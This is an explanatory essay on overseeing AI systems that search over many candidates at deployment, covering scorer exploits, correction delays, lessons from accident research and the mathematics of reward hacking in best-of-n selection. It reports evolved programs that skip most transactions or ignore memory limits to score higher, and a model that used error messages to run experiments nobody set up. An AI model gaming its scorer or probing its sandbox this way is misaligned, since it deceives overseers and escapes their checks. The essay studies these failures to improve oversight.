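# Overseeing AI systems that try thousands of candidates at deployment

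## Search at deployment and what overseeing it means

Some AI systems answer a request by searching. A language model writes many attempts, a program scores each one, and the system returns the attempt with the highest score. Engineers use such searches to speed up software, find mathematical constructions and tune the training of other models. Since mid-2026, Google Cloud has offered AlphaEvolve, a code-writing search system from Google DeepMind, as a product that any customer can run on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). A person overseeing a search receives one result out of hundreds or thousands after the selection is finished, whereas a person overseeing a chatbot can read what the chatbot writes.

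### One task, three searches

Consider a program that schedules database transactions. Some transactions touch the same records and have to wait for each other, so a good order finishes the batch sooner. The time from the start of the batch to its end is the makespan. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, had a language model write schedulers for three workloads of 100 transactions each. A test program ran each scheduler and computed

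score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan),

so that a makespan of 227 earns 4,386 points and a shorter one earns more. Every scheduler the model writes is a *candidate*: one answer, program or course of action that a search produces and may keep or discard. The test program is the *scorer*. It ranks the candidates and stands in for what people want, which here is a database that gets through its work quickly. A *session* is one continuous run of the search, from the setting of the task to the return of a result.

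The simplest search draws independent samples. An engineer sends the model the same task description 1,000 times, and the model writes each scheduler without seeing the others. The scorer runs them all, the software keeps the highest-scoring one, and the engineer normally sees only that scheduler and its score. This is *best-of-n sampling*. As n grows, the winner tends to differ more from what the model typically writes. The samples can be drawn in parallel, so the search is fast. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave this method and an evolutionary system the same $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems. Sampling took one to three hours per problem, while the evolutionary system took about ten.

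An *evolutionary code search* starts from a scheduler that already works. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The software picks a parent program and a few other past programs from a database, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks the model for edits. It applies the edits, the scorer runs the new program, and the software saves the program and its score to the database, where it may become a parent. Because the search keeps a population of programs, a single cheating program with an inflated score can spread, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns. Including past programs in the prompt also costs money. On the scheduling task, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that one evolved candidate used about seven times as many tokens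 (the word fragments in which models read and write) as one independent sample.

The engineer sees the top-ranked programs from an evolutionary run. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives a command that fetches the five best. The service also stores the source code of the others, but a session may produce 100,000 programs, and few people will read those. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score for every candidate "with no human intervention", so it cannot search on a problem where a person must judge each solution.

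The remaining way is to hand the job to an agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the output. The agent receives the scheduler's code, access to the scorer and an instruction to make the program faster. It changes something, runs the test, reads the score or the error message, keeps or reverts the change, and repeats the process. Each tested version is a candidate. The agent carries forward the best version so far and its own record of what failed. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The blog post *karpathy/autoresearch* describes the person's part as starting the agent in the evening and finding a log in the morning.

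### Optimization during use

None of these searches retrains the model, so its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from the first candidate to the last. (Novikov and colleagues cite an exception, a system whose designers fine-tune the model while the evolution runs.) All the improvement comes from selection and, in the evolutionary and agent runs, from what the model reads along the way. A model with fixed weights that improves its attempts by reading the results of earlier ones is an *in-context optimizer*. Independent sampling doesn't use one, because every prompt is identical.

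A model can use debugging feedback for other purposes. In the experiments that *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes, when a program crashed, the model received the error message. In one run of a variant labelled "No-analysis", a DeepSeek model first checked whether text it placed in an error message would come back. It then submitted a program that simulated about 150 rules on data it had generated itself and returned the rankings in the error text. As far as the audit shows, this did not leak hidden test data or inflate the score. But the model had found a way to run extra experiments that nobody had set up for it, and it did so within a session, with no training involved.

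Search at deployment matters for oversight because tests done before release cover only the model's weights. Someone else later chooses the scorer, which determines what the search selects for, and the number of candidates, which affects how strongly it selects. With AlphaEvolve, Google supplies the model and the search loop, and the customer writes and runs the scorer.

### Constraints and exploits

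A *constraint* is a limit the search is meant to respect, whether or not the scorer checks it. For example, a scheduler must run every transaction. The scorer in Oved and colleagues' experiments did not check this, only that the returned list was a reordering of its own items, so a list with a single item would pass.

AdaEvolve, one of the three evolutionary strategies compared, produced a program that scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Its makespan fell to 46 and its score rose to 21,277, against 4,386 for the best program that did the whole job. This program is an *exploit*, a candidate that scores well by breaking a constraint or using an error in the scorer. A score that large would make anyone suspicious. The best program from another strategy, OpenEvolve, is more worrying because its score might be mistaken for a real improvement. It left out about 45 of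 the 300 transactions and scored 4,973, about 13% above the best complete scheduler.

Such exploits were rare. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the winning programs for their later paper, the winner failed the coverage check in 3 of 120 scheduling runs. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found none among 118 winners. Rarity is weak protection, though, because a search returns only the highest-scoring candidate, which can be the one exploit among thousands.

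The same gap appears in two other papers. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) studies programs that select which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space runs short. Two evolved programs kept everything, because the scorer didn't check whether the returned list fit in the available space. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a generated program caught the error triggered by an undefined memory limit and continued past the limit.

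Google's guidance on how to build a constraint into a scorer is inconsistent. Google Cloud tells customers to make correctness a hard gate, so that a wrong candidate fails however fast it is. But its *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard limits, because a score that rises as a candidate gets closer to compliance helps guide the search. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may find it can score higher by ignoring the penalty. For a limit that must hold, the gate seems better and worth some loss of speed. Neither method helps with a limit that nobody thought to write down.

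### Searches that only compute and searches that act

The 297 skipped transactions existed only in a test file, so no real payments went missing and the researchers could discard the program at no cost beyond the computing bill. Mistakes during the search were similarly harmless when Google used AlphaEvolve on its own data centres. Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules for assigning jobs to machines in a simulator fed with past workloads. They then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen before using it across Google's machines, where it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They also limited what a bad rule could do by having it rank only machines that the existing scheduler has already found able to run the job.

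Now suppose the engineer gives the agent the live database. The agent tries one ordering on real transactions, measures the time and tries another. A version that skips 99 transactions in 100 now loses customers' orders during the test, before there is any result to review. A *side effect* is a change that a candidate makes outside the search, such as a sent message or an altered file. If candidates are only computed and scored, a person who has seen none of the search can still refuse its result. But if attempts have side effects, they may do harm before that person sees the result, and refusing it does not undo the harm.

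Whether candidates have side effects depends on where they run. A thousand independent samples tested on a live database would have side effects, while an agent confined to a copy of it would have none. The isolation has to be enforced, because scoring a program means executing it, and a running program can in principle read files or open connections. Google Cloud leaves the scorer's networking, security and access controls to the customer. In Google's introductory tutorial, candidates run on the user's own machine through Python's exec() function, which on its own blocks very little. In *AgenticEvolve*, error messages revealed the location of the scorer's file in 120 of 131 failed evaluations. An audit found no program that used this information, which is reassuring about those programs but is little evidence that the isolation was secure.

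### What a correction takes

When a search breaks a constraint, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and stop the search. The *correction delay* is the time all four steps take, from the violation until people have stopped the search.

The scheduling experiments show how each step can take longer than expected. Noticing the exploit was hard because the logs recorded scores but not the number of transactions scheduled. Oved and colleagues had to rerun the programs to find out, and they recommend storing one coverage figure per candidate, which would have avoided the reruns. Understanding it was easier, since a person can read a program and see that it returns one item. Novikov and colleagues give readability as one reason for evolving code for the data centres instead of training a neural network by trial and error. The decision about what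 to do with the exploit changed between papers. In *Evolution or Illusion?* the researchers knew about it but kept it in their tables to stay comparable with earlier work on the benchmark. In the later paper they excluded it, and AdaEvolve's lead over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. Stopping left nothing to repair, because none of the programs had acted on the world. With the live database, stopping would mean cutting off the agent's access and then finding out which orders were gone.

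The search continues throughout the correction delay. AdaEvolve's runs on the scheduling task went on for all 200 rounds, although it had reached its best score by the 40th. The number of candidates tried after a violation is roughly the search rate times the correction delay. The evolutionary system that Gideoni and colleagues tested completed 500 to 800 rounds in about ten hours, or 50 to 80 an hour. If it broke a constraint at midnight and an engineer stopped it at eight in the morning, it would have run another 400 to 640 rounds. In a sealed test, those rounds waste computing time and may fill the population with copies of the exploit, while on a live system each one could repeat the harm.

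Oversight allows *human-paced correction* when people can notice, understand and stop a problem before much more of it happens. Under the rule above, developers can either slow the search or shorten the delay, and they have three main tools for doing so. A *rate limit* caps the number of candidates, calls or actions per unit of time (a related *search budget* caps the total for a session). An *approval gate* is a point where the system must wait for a person's consent. A *tripwire* is a condition, fixed in advance, that automatically stops the search when met. One example is a scheduler that finishes in microseconds, which Google Cloud treats as a sign that the program has hard-coded its answer.

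Current products have some of these controls, though their makers did not build them mainly to catch violations. Google Cloud lets AlphaEvolve customers pause a session manually and cap its running time, its total number of programs and the number in progress at once. The service pauses a session automatically only after a period of inactivity (two or five hours by default, depending on the region, or less if the customer chooses), so it would not pause an active search that is breaking a constraint. The question to settle is whether rate limits, approval gates and tripwires can make a search wait for people when speed is the reason for running it.

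## Slow drift in organizations and fast drift in a search

Before language models wrote programs, accident researchers were studying how everyday efforts to work efficiently lead people past a safety limit. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, set out an influential model of this process after decades of research on industrial risk. He described ordinary work as an "adaptive search", so the comparison with a search is partly his own.

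### Three boundaries

Written instructions leave many choices to the people doing a job. A ferry crew has to load the ship and sail on time, but it decides what to do first and which steps to shorten on a busy day. People make these choices by trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion, the random jitter of molecules in a gas.

Work varies within three boundaries. An organization cannot cover its costs past the boundary of economic failure, and people cannot keep up past the boundary of unacceptable workload. Work still gets done past the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, but an accident may follow. Managers push work away from economic failure by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures push work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only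 while someone keeps them up. The random variations in the work therefore add up to a steady migration towards accidents, although nobody intends it.

People often cannot see that boundary. Designers of hazardous plants install several protections so that one can fail without harm, but this also means the people responsible may not notice when one is breached. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, trucks routinely carried excess loads, the company took too many passengers, and managers put the crew under time pressure. Different people made these decisions at different times to save money or time, and none of them could tell how much the others had already reduced the safety margin.

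Rasmussen doubts that wider margins solve this, because people adapt to them and use the extra room. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

### How people get used to a breach

NASA had seen warnings before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and on some flights the gas eroded them, which the design did not allow for. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) traces NASA's growing acceptance of the problem from 1981. In January 1986, on the 25th shuttle launch, a joint leaked, and NASA lost Challenger and its crew of seven.

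Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept what they would once have treated as a fault. She attributes it to the pattern of information that reached the engineers. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Over time, damage became so frequent that it seemed normal for the machine. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, one repair used heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and NASA came to regard the risk as acceptable because the shuttle kept coming home.

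NASA had a procedure for catching such mistakes. Before every launch, engineers had to defend their risk assessments in a four-level Flight Readiness Review. But the senior reviewers relied on analyses from the same project groups that had already judged the erosion safe, so they confirmed that judgment. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected too seldom. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia to another fault it had come to accept, foam breaking off the fuel tank.

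Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, called a related process *practical drift* in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His case is the 1994 accident in which two US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Responsibilities in the area had become unclear. A surveillance officer believed she tracked aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller to the north believed she was also tracking those in his area. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, more than 1,000 sorties took place before one ended in such a shootdown.

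### The same parts in a search

Most parts of Rasmussen's model have a counterpart in the database scheduler from the previous section. The variation comes from new samples or edits to old programs. The gradient comes from the score, because the software keeps higher-scoring candidates. The boundary is the unchecked rule that every transaction must run.

The analogy is looser for the other two boundaries. The search drops programs that score too low, much as an organization drops unprofitable practices, and a time limit can stop programs that run too long. Software enforces both limits, so the search can drift only where nobody wrote a check. The workers' wish for an easier day has no clear equivalent, since the scorer gives no points for a program that was easy to write.

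Like a safety campaign, a penalty in the score holds candidates back only while it outweighs what they gain by breaking the rule. A hard gate rejects any candidate that breaks the rule, whatever the gain. But a gate can still have Rasmussen's problem with margins. If an engineer sets a limit of 90% of memory to keep some in reserve, and candidates score better with more memory, the search will tend towards 90%.

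Practical drift fits a search less well. The task description resembles a written procedure, and the scorer determines what gets rewarded in practice. In Snook's account, practice moves away from written procedure over years. In the scheduling experiments, the scorer and the task description already differed in the first round because the scorer never had a coverage check, and the search only had to produce a candidate that exploited the omission. This early mismatch helps the overseer, who can compare the task description with the scorer before the session starts.

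The largest difference is that people in an organization have time to act between steps. NASA launched the shuttle 25 times from April 1981 to January 1986, or about once every ten weeks. The evolutionary system that Gideoni and colleagues tested would complete 25 rounds in half an hour. In ten weeks, engineers can inspect the returned hardware, argue about it, ask for a delay and learn from a near miss. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, recalls that the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India had a similar but far less harmful leak the year before its 1984 disaster. In an unattended session, a program that almost breaks a constraint is only recorded in a log. No colleague is there to object, and an audit comes only after the search has chosen its winner.

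Yet NASA had the ten weeks, the damaged rings and the warnings, and it launched anyway. Vaughan argues that a long build-up gives people more chances to intervene, not that they will take them. Inspectors can also miss the danger. *Accidents, Normal* reports that US safety officials declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas, then called the plant an accident waiting to happen. Slowing a search would give its overseers time, but if they see only the score, they are judging a risk with figures from the process that missed it, as NASA's senior reviewers did.

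### Why feedback has to be faster than the process

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. In her view, accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to enforce the constraints that keep it safe. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, which she wrote with Allen and Storey, applies this idea to the Black Hawk case. Snook looks at how practice drifted from procedure, while Leveson and her coauthors ask which controls at each level of command should have prevented the shooting.

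Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how it behaves and information about its current state. Engineers who leave a search running overnight have the first three, at least roughly. They lack the information because they are asleep and because the log may hold the wrong figures. Leveson describes a similar problem in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators commanded a valve to move and an indicator seemed to confirm that it had, but the indicator was wired to show only that power had reached the valve. The scheduling logs were flawed in the same way because they recorded scores but not coverage.

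Good information can also come too late. The search rate times the correction delay gives the number of steps a process takes before people stop it. If each step moves it a distance *v* towards a boundary, then at *r* steps an hour and with a delay of *T* hours it moves

overshoot = *v* × *r* × *T*.

To stop drift at a boundary, overseers have to act before it gets there, because it continues until their action takes effect. A two-week review fits between shuttle launches, so people could in principle stop after any flight. But even a ten-minute delay lets a search that runs 60 rounds an hour get ten rounds ahead of its overseer, which is too many if one bad step does lasting harm.

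People can compensate for a delay by predicting where the process is going and acting early. This works for a ship or a reactor, which approaches its limit gradually, but it works poorly for programs, because one edit can turn a scheduler that runs every transaction into one that skips nearly all of them. The formula assumes steady movement, so it understates the problem when a search can change abruptly.

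Another remedy, which Leveson says is common, is to hand control to a lower level that gets its information sooner. In a search, that would be an automatic check between one candidate and the next. But such a check follows its instructions whether or not they suit the situation. At a chemical plant in England, the designers programmed the control computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all settings unchanged. When a gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, the computer sounded the alarm and held the cooling water at its low starting rate. Because the chemical reaction continued while the settings stayed fixed, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though every component had worked as specified.

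### Slack

In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argues that major accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*. Complexity lets small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another without delay and in a fixed order, with little time, staff or supplies to spare, so a failure spreads before the operators understand it. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can postpone a step, find a substitute or reverse a mistaken decision.

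Perrow thought some of the most dangerous systems should be abandoned. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic, because engineers can often loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Dulac and colleagues share Perrow's distrust of extra safety devices, however. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Dulac and colleagues would rather remove the hazard, which for the database scheduler means testing on a copy.

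A search on a sealed copy is loosely coupled by Perrow's definition, because it can pause all night between two candidates without harm. It runs without slack only because its operators want it to be fast, so adding slack would do nothing worse than slow it down. Slack is harder to add for an agent working on the live database, where mistakes matter more, because customers are waiting, a half-finished change may leave records in disorder, and a pause can itself cause harm.

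Perrow also saw a conflict over who should respond to a failure. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from a central authority, while complexity requires people close to the work who can make sense of what they see. A fast search has a similar conflict. Software can react between two candidates but detects only the failures that someone described in advance, whereas a person may recognize a new kind of failure but needs time.

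His theory does not apply to every case here. *Accidents, Normal* does not count Challenger as a true system accident, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. The scheduling exploit isn't one either, because it needed only one missing check rather than a strange interaction of small failures.

### Where the comparison holds

Unlike an organization, a search has no beliefs about risk that can erode. Vaughan observes that people at NASA had defended their decisions in front of colleagues, which made those decisions harder to reverse. Budget cuts later undid some of the reforms that followed Challenger, whereas a new line in a scorer's code stays until somebody edits it. Engineers can also log every candidate, pause a sealed search and rerun any stored program, as Oved and colleagues did, while NASA could not refly its earlier missions with a different seal.

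The people who run searches can still drift. Suppose an engineer accepts a winning program each morning without checking it because earlier winners caused no trouble. That engineer is forming the habit that Vaughan describes. This drift happens over weeks, however fast the search is, and it will not appear in a log of the session.

Best-of-n sampling does not drift. Each draw is independent, so the 900th scheduler is no more likely to skip transactions than the first, and the order of the draws does not affect which one wins (ties aside). The search returns exploits only because it selects the highest-scoring draw. If one draw in a thousand breaks the constraint and such a draw always scores highest, a session of 1,000 draws returns an exploit about 63% of the time. Rasmussen's gradient and unguarded boundary both apply, but there is no gradual migration toward the boundary, so watching the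 early draws for a worsening trend would give no warning.

Evolutionary code search comes closest to the full model. High-scoring programs become parents, so a program that breaks a constraint can act as a precedent for later ones, as an early decision did at NASA. Engineers can remove the precedent by deleting the program and its descendants, and a new session that starts from a clean program doesn't inherit it. But if they start the next session from the old archive, or from a winner they never checked, the exploit carries over. The new session builds on it as ordinary working code, much as new staff at NASA inherited the view that erosion was safe.

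An agent that retries also builds on its earlier steps, through the version it keeps and its notes on what worked. Deleting both removes that influence. The agent is closer to Snook's account than an evolutionary search with a fixed scorer is in one respect, because an agent with write access can change the files its tests depend on and so widen the gap between the written task and the actual test during the session. An agent is also the most likely of the three to work on live systems, where replaying its log does not recreate the conditions it changed. Feedback on such an agent has to arrive before its next harmful action, so reviewing even a perfect record the next morning is too late.

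## Best-of-n sampling and the errors of the scorer

Best-of-n sampling draws its candidates independently, so problems arise when the software picks the winner. The basic method has only one setting, the number of samples n. A larger n allows a better winner but also makes selection favour the scorer's mistakes more strongly.

A test program can score a scheduler, but not an essay or a piece of advice. For such tasks, developers use a *reward model*, usually a language model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Most research on best-of-n sampling deals with reward models, though the arithmetic is the same for a test program.

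### The winner's curse

Every score has two parts:

score = true value + error.

The true value is what people would give the candidate if they knew everything about it, and the error is the score minus the true value. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0. Choosing the highest score favours candidates with a high true value, but also those whose errors raise their scores. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, although the errors of all the candidates average zero. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bid is typically more than the item is worth.

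The size of the effect depends on how far the largest of n normal draws lies above the mean. On average it is about 1.5 standard deviations for n = 10, 3.2 for n = 1,000 and 3.9 for n = 10,000. Call this number *m*. If true values have a standard deviation of *a* and errors one of *b*, then scores have a standard deviation of *s* = √(*a*² + *b*²), and the winner has on average

true value = *m* × *a*² / *s*

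error = *m* × *b*² / *s*.

With *a* = *b* = 1, the best of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.2, half of it true value and half error. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value, and the best of 10,000 scores 5.4, of which 2.7 is true value. The winner's error and true value both grow with n. The gains get smaller because *m* increases only about as fast as √(2 ln n).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the matching rule for a single candidate in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With these distributions, a candidate's expected true value is its score times *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²). An overseer who knew the two spreads could discount any winning score by that factor. Under the same rule, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, even with a poor scorer. If errors are three times as spread out as true values, 1,000 draws still raise the true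 value by 1.0 over a single draw, compared with 3.2 for a perfect scorer.

Measuring again corrects some errors. If the winning scheduler looked fast because a busy machine happened to be quiet during its run, a second run has a new error that averages zero, and the score drops from 4.6 towards 2.3. Rerunning does not help when the scorer makes the same error on a candidate every time. A scheduler that skips transactions scores just as well the second time, and a reward model that overrates long answers will overrate the same long answer again.

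### Errors with heavier tails

The steady rise in true value depends on normally distributed errors, which are hardly ever very large. If instead the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, slightly less than in the example with *b* = 1. (Their average of 1.5 doesn't affect the ranking, because it raises every score equally.) Yet the largest of 1,000 such errors averages 13.5 and the largest of 10,000 averages 29, while the best true value among 10,000 candidates is still about 3.9.

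The highest-scoring candidate then nearly always has a huge error, and its true value is close to that of a random draw. Its expected true value is 0 at n = 1 and rises at first, but falls to about 0.4 by n = 1,000 and about 0.2 by n = 10,000. With normal errors, it was 2.3 at n = 1,000 and 2.7 at n = 10,000.

A developer who compared these two scorers by the typical size of their errors would slightly prefer the heavy-tailed one. Ordinary samples contain few of the errors that determine which candidate a large search selects, so a low average error on those samples is weak evidence that the selected candidate's score is accurate.

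### One exploit in a thousand

An exploit can act like a single enormous error. The scheduler that ran one transaction per workload scored almost five times as high as the best complete one, so every honest candidate would lose to it. Suppose a share p of the model's samples are exploits that outscore every honest candidate. The search returns an honest candidate only if all n samples are honest, so an exploit wins with probability

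1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives the results for p = 0.001, assuming that the scorer makes no errors on honest candidates, that their true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that an exploit is worth 0, the same as an average candidate.

| Samples (n) | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
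| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

The selected candidate's true value peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 samples. Beyond that, each extra sample is more likely to add an exploit than to improve on the best candidate that isn't an exploit. If exploits cause harm, the peak comes earlier, and the selected candidate can be worse than a random sample.

The formula describes the worst case because it assumes that no honest candidate can outscore an exploit. An exploit with a modest score could lose to a very good honest candidate in a large enough sample. Still, the scheduler that left out about 45 transactions needed only a small lead to win.

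Checking the model's ordinary output is a poor way to find such exploits. If one sample in a thousand is an exploit, someone who reads 100 random samples has about a 10% chance of seeing one. To be 95% confident that the share is below one in a thousand, they would need to read about 3,000 samples without finding any. Using smaller sessions doesn't remove the risk, because 100 sessions of ten samples have the same 63% chance of returning at least one exploit as one session of 1,000.

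The formula does not depend on time, so spreading 1,000 draws over a week leaves the odds of at least one exploit at 63%. Slowing the search helps only if people use the week to inspect candidates or repair the scorer. Drawing fewer samples does lower the odds. If candidates are tested on a live system, a session of 1,000 samples would also run one exploit on average during testing, whichever candidate the software returned.

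### Measuring how hard a search selects

Researchers often measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers a search returns and the answers the base model writes on its own. For best-of-n it is

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives its result in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. The result is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. At 5.9 nats, a search is typically about 370 times as likely to return its winning answer as the model is to produce that answer in a single draw.

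This formula depends only on n. At n = 1,000, it gives 5.9 nats for a perfect scorer, a scorer with one exploit in a thousand, and a scorer that assigns every answer a fixed but meaningless number. The divergence therefore measures how far selection has moved the output from what the model usually writes, not whether the output improved. Limiting the divergence is also an imperfect safeguard. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who found that penalizing divergence during training does not prevent the damage from heavy-tailed errors.

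The formula is exact only if no two samples tie. If a model writes only two answers to a question, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.7 nats, however many samples the software draws. The limit is higher if the higher-scoring answer is rarer, reaching 4.6 nats when the model writes that answer 1% of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves tighter upper bounds for models that can repeat an answer.

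### The first careful measurements

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true value in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of people. They called it the gold model. They used its preferences to train smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then selected answers with the small scorers and checked the winners with the gold model. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that best-of-n followed

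gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the scorer. This curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls. They had chosen its form using at most 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict their results for up to 60,000.

Larger scorers had a smaller *β*, so the gold score declined more slowly. A larger base model gained less from selection but reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the score, needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using divergence to compare the two methods.

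Normally distributed errors cannot produce the fall in gold-model scores that Gao and colleagues observed. They suspect that strong selection mainly finds answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the scorer keeps giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. The gold model also has flaws, which the experiment could not detect because it treated that model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

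Earlier researchers found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained smaller scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each scorer, they tested values of n up to 8,192 to find the one that gave the highest average gold score. This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest scorer, though, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

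Their theory gives two limits on what selection can gain when true values are normal with a standard deviation of *σ*. With a divergence of *K*, no method can gain more than *σ*√(2*K*), which is 3.4*σ* at n = 1,000. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer comes close, gaining 3.2*σ*. The other limit depends on the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data and grows just as slowly. Once a search reaches this second limit, more samples bring no further gain and may do harm.

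### How wrong the winner can be

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume nothing about the shape of the scorer's errors, only that its mean squared error is *ε*² on the answers that the base model usually writes. They compare the winner with the output of a better model, which may be imaginary. The comparison depends on *coverage*, *C*, which is the ratio of the better model's probability of writing an answer to the base model's, averaged over the better model's output. A low *C* means that the base model writes the better model's answers often enough for sampling to find them.

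Their main theorem limits how far best-of-n falls short of the better model in average true reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

*C*/n + √(n × *ε*²).

The *C*/n term shrinks as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The *ε* term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the base model. An answer that was too rare to affect the scorer's average error can then be selected often.

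If *C* = 10 and *ε* = 0.01, each part of the bound is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the error part reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-n actually gets worse at about this rate. No method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than √(*C* × *ε*²), which is about 0.03 here, and on some problems no choice of n brings best-of-n close to that. Best-of-n can get close when coverage holds for every answer, not just on average.

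Huang and colleagues tested the theory by drawing 20,000 answers per problem from several small language models and selecting among them with four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew when they used OASST, the smallest reward model. At n = 8,192, Phi-3-Mini's accuracy was 5.6% lower than with no selection. With ArmoRM, the largest reward model, the same number of samples raised accuracy by 13.1%. An n that is safe with one scorer can therefore reduce accuracy with another, and Huang and colleagues warn that the n at which selection becomes harmful may also differ from prompt to prompt.

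### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call that point the *hacking threshold*, the setting beyond which true reward falls while the score keeps rising. They describe four ways true reward can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Since true reward can rise throughout, their claim that reward hacking is inevitable for this family of methods is too strong.

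Their analysis converts scores to percentile ranks, so that the base model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They state that true reward can change direction at most once as n grows, however it varies across those ranks. This seems too general. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 1, the top 1% by score have 0, the top 0.01% have 1 again, and the top 0.0001% have 0. The winner's average true reward is then about 0.1 at n = 1,000, 0.9 at n = 100,000 and almost 0 at n = 10 million, so it falls, rises and falls again. A single peak is still plausible for a scorer that goes wrong only near the top of its range, but an engineer who has found one peak has not ruled out more reversals at larger n.

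Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the threshold. The engineer first collects a sample of answers, with the score and true reward of each. HedgeTune ranks the answers by score, uses the ranking to calculate how the winner's average true reward changes with n, and solves for the n at which it stops rising. The engineer does this calibration once, before deploying the search.

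The true rewards are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model, so the calibration is only as good as that judge. The sample also has to be large enough to include rare exploits. If exploits make up one answer in a thousand, a sample of 500 will probably contain none, and HedgeTune will then set n too high.

One experiment tested the idea on 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. One reward model provided the "true" reward, and much smaller models were trained to imitate it, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels wrong. In runs where true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, it was possible to find the peak and stop there. In runs where the smaller model's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was no selection.

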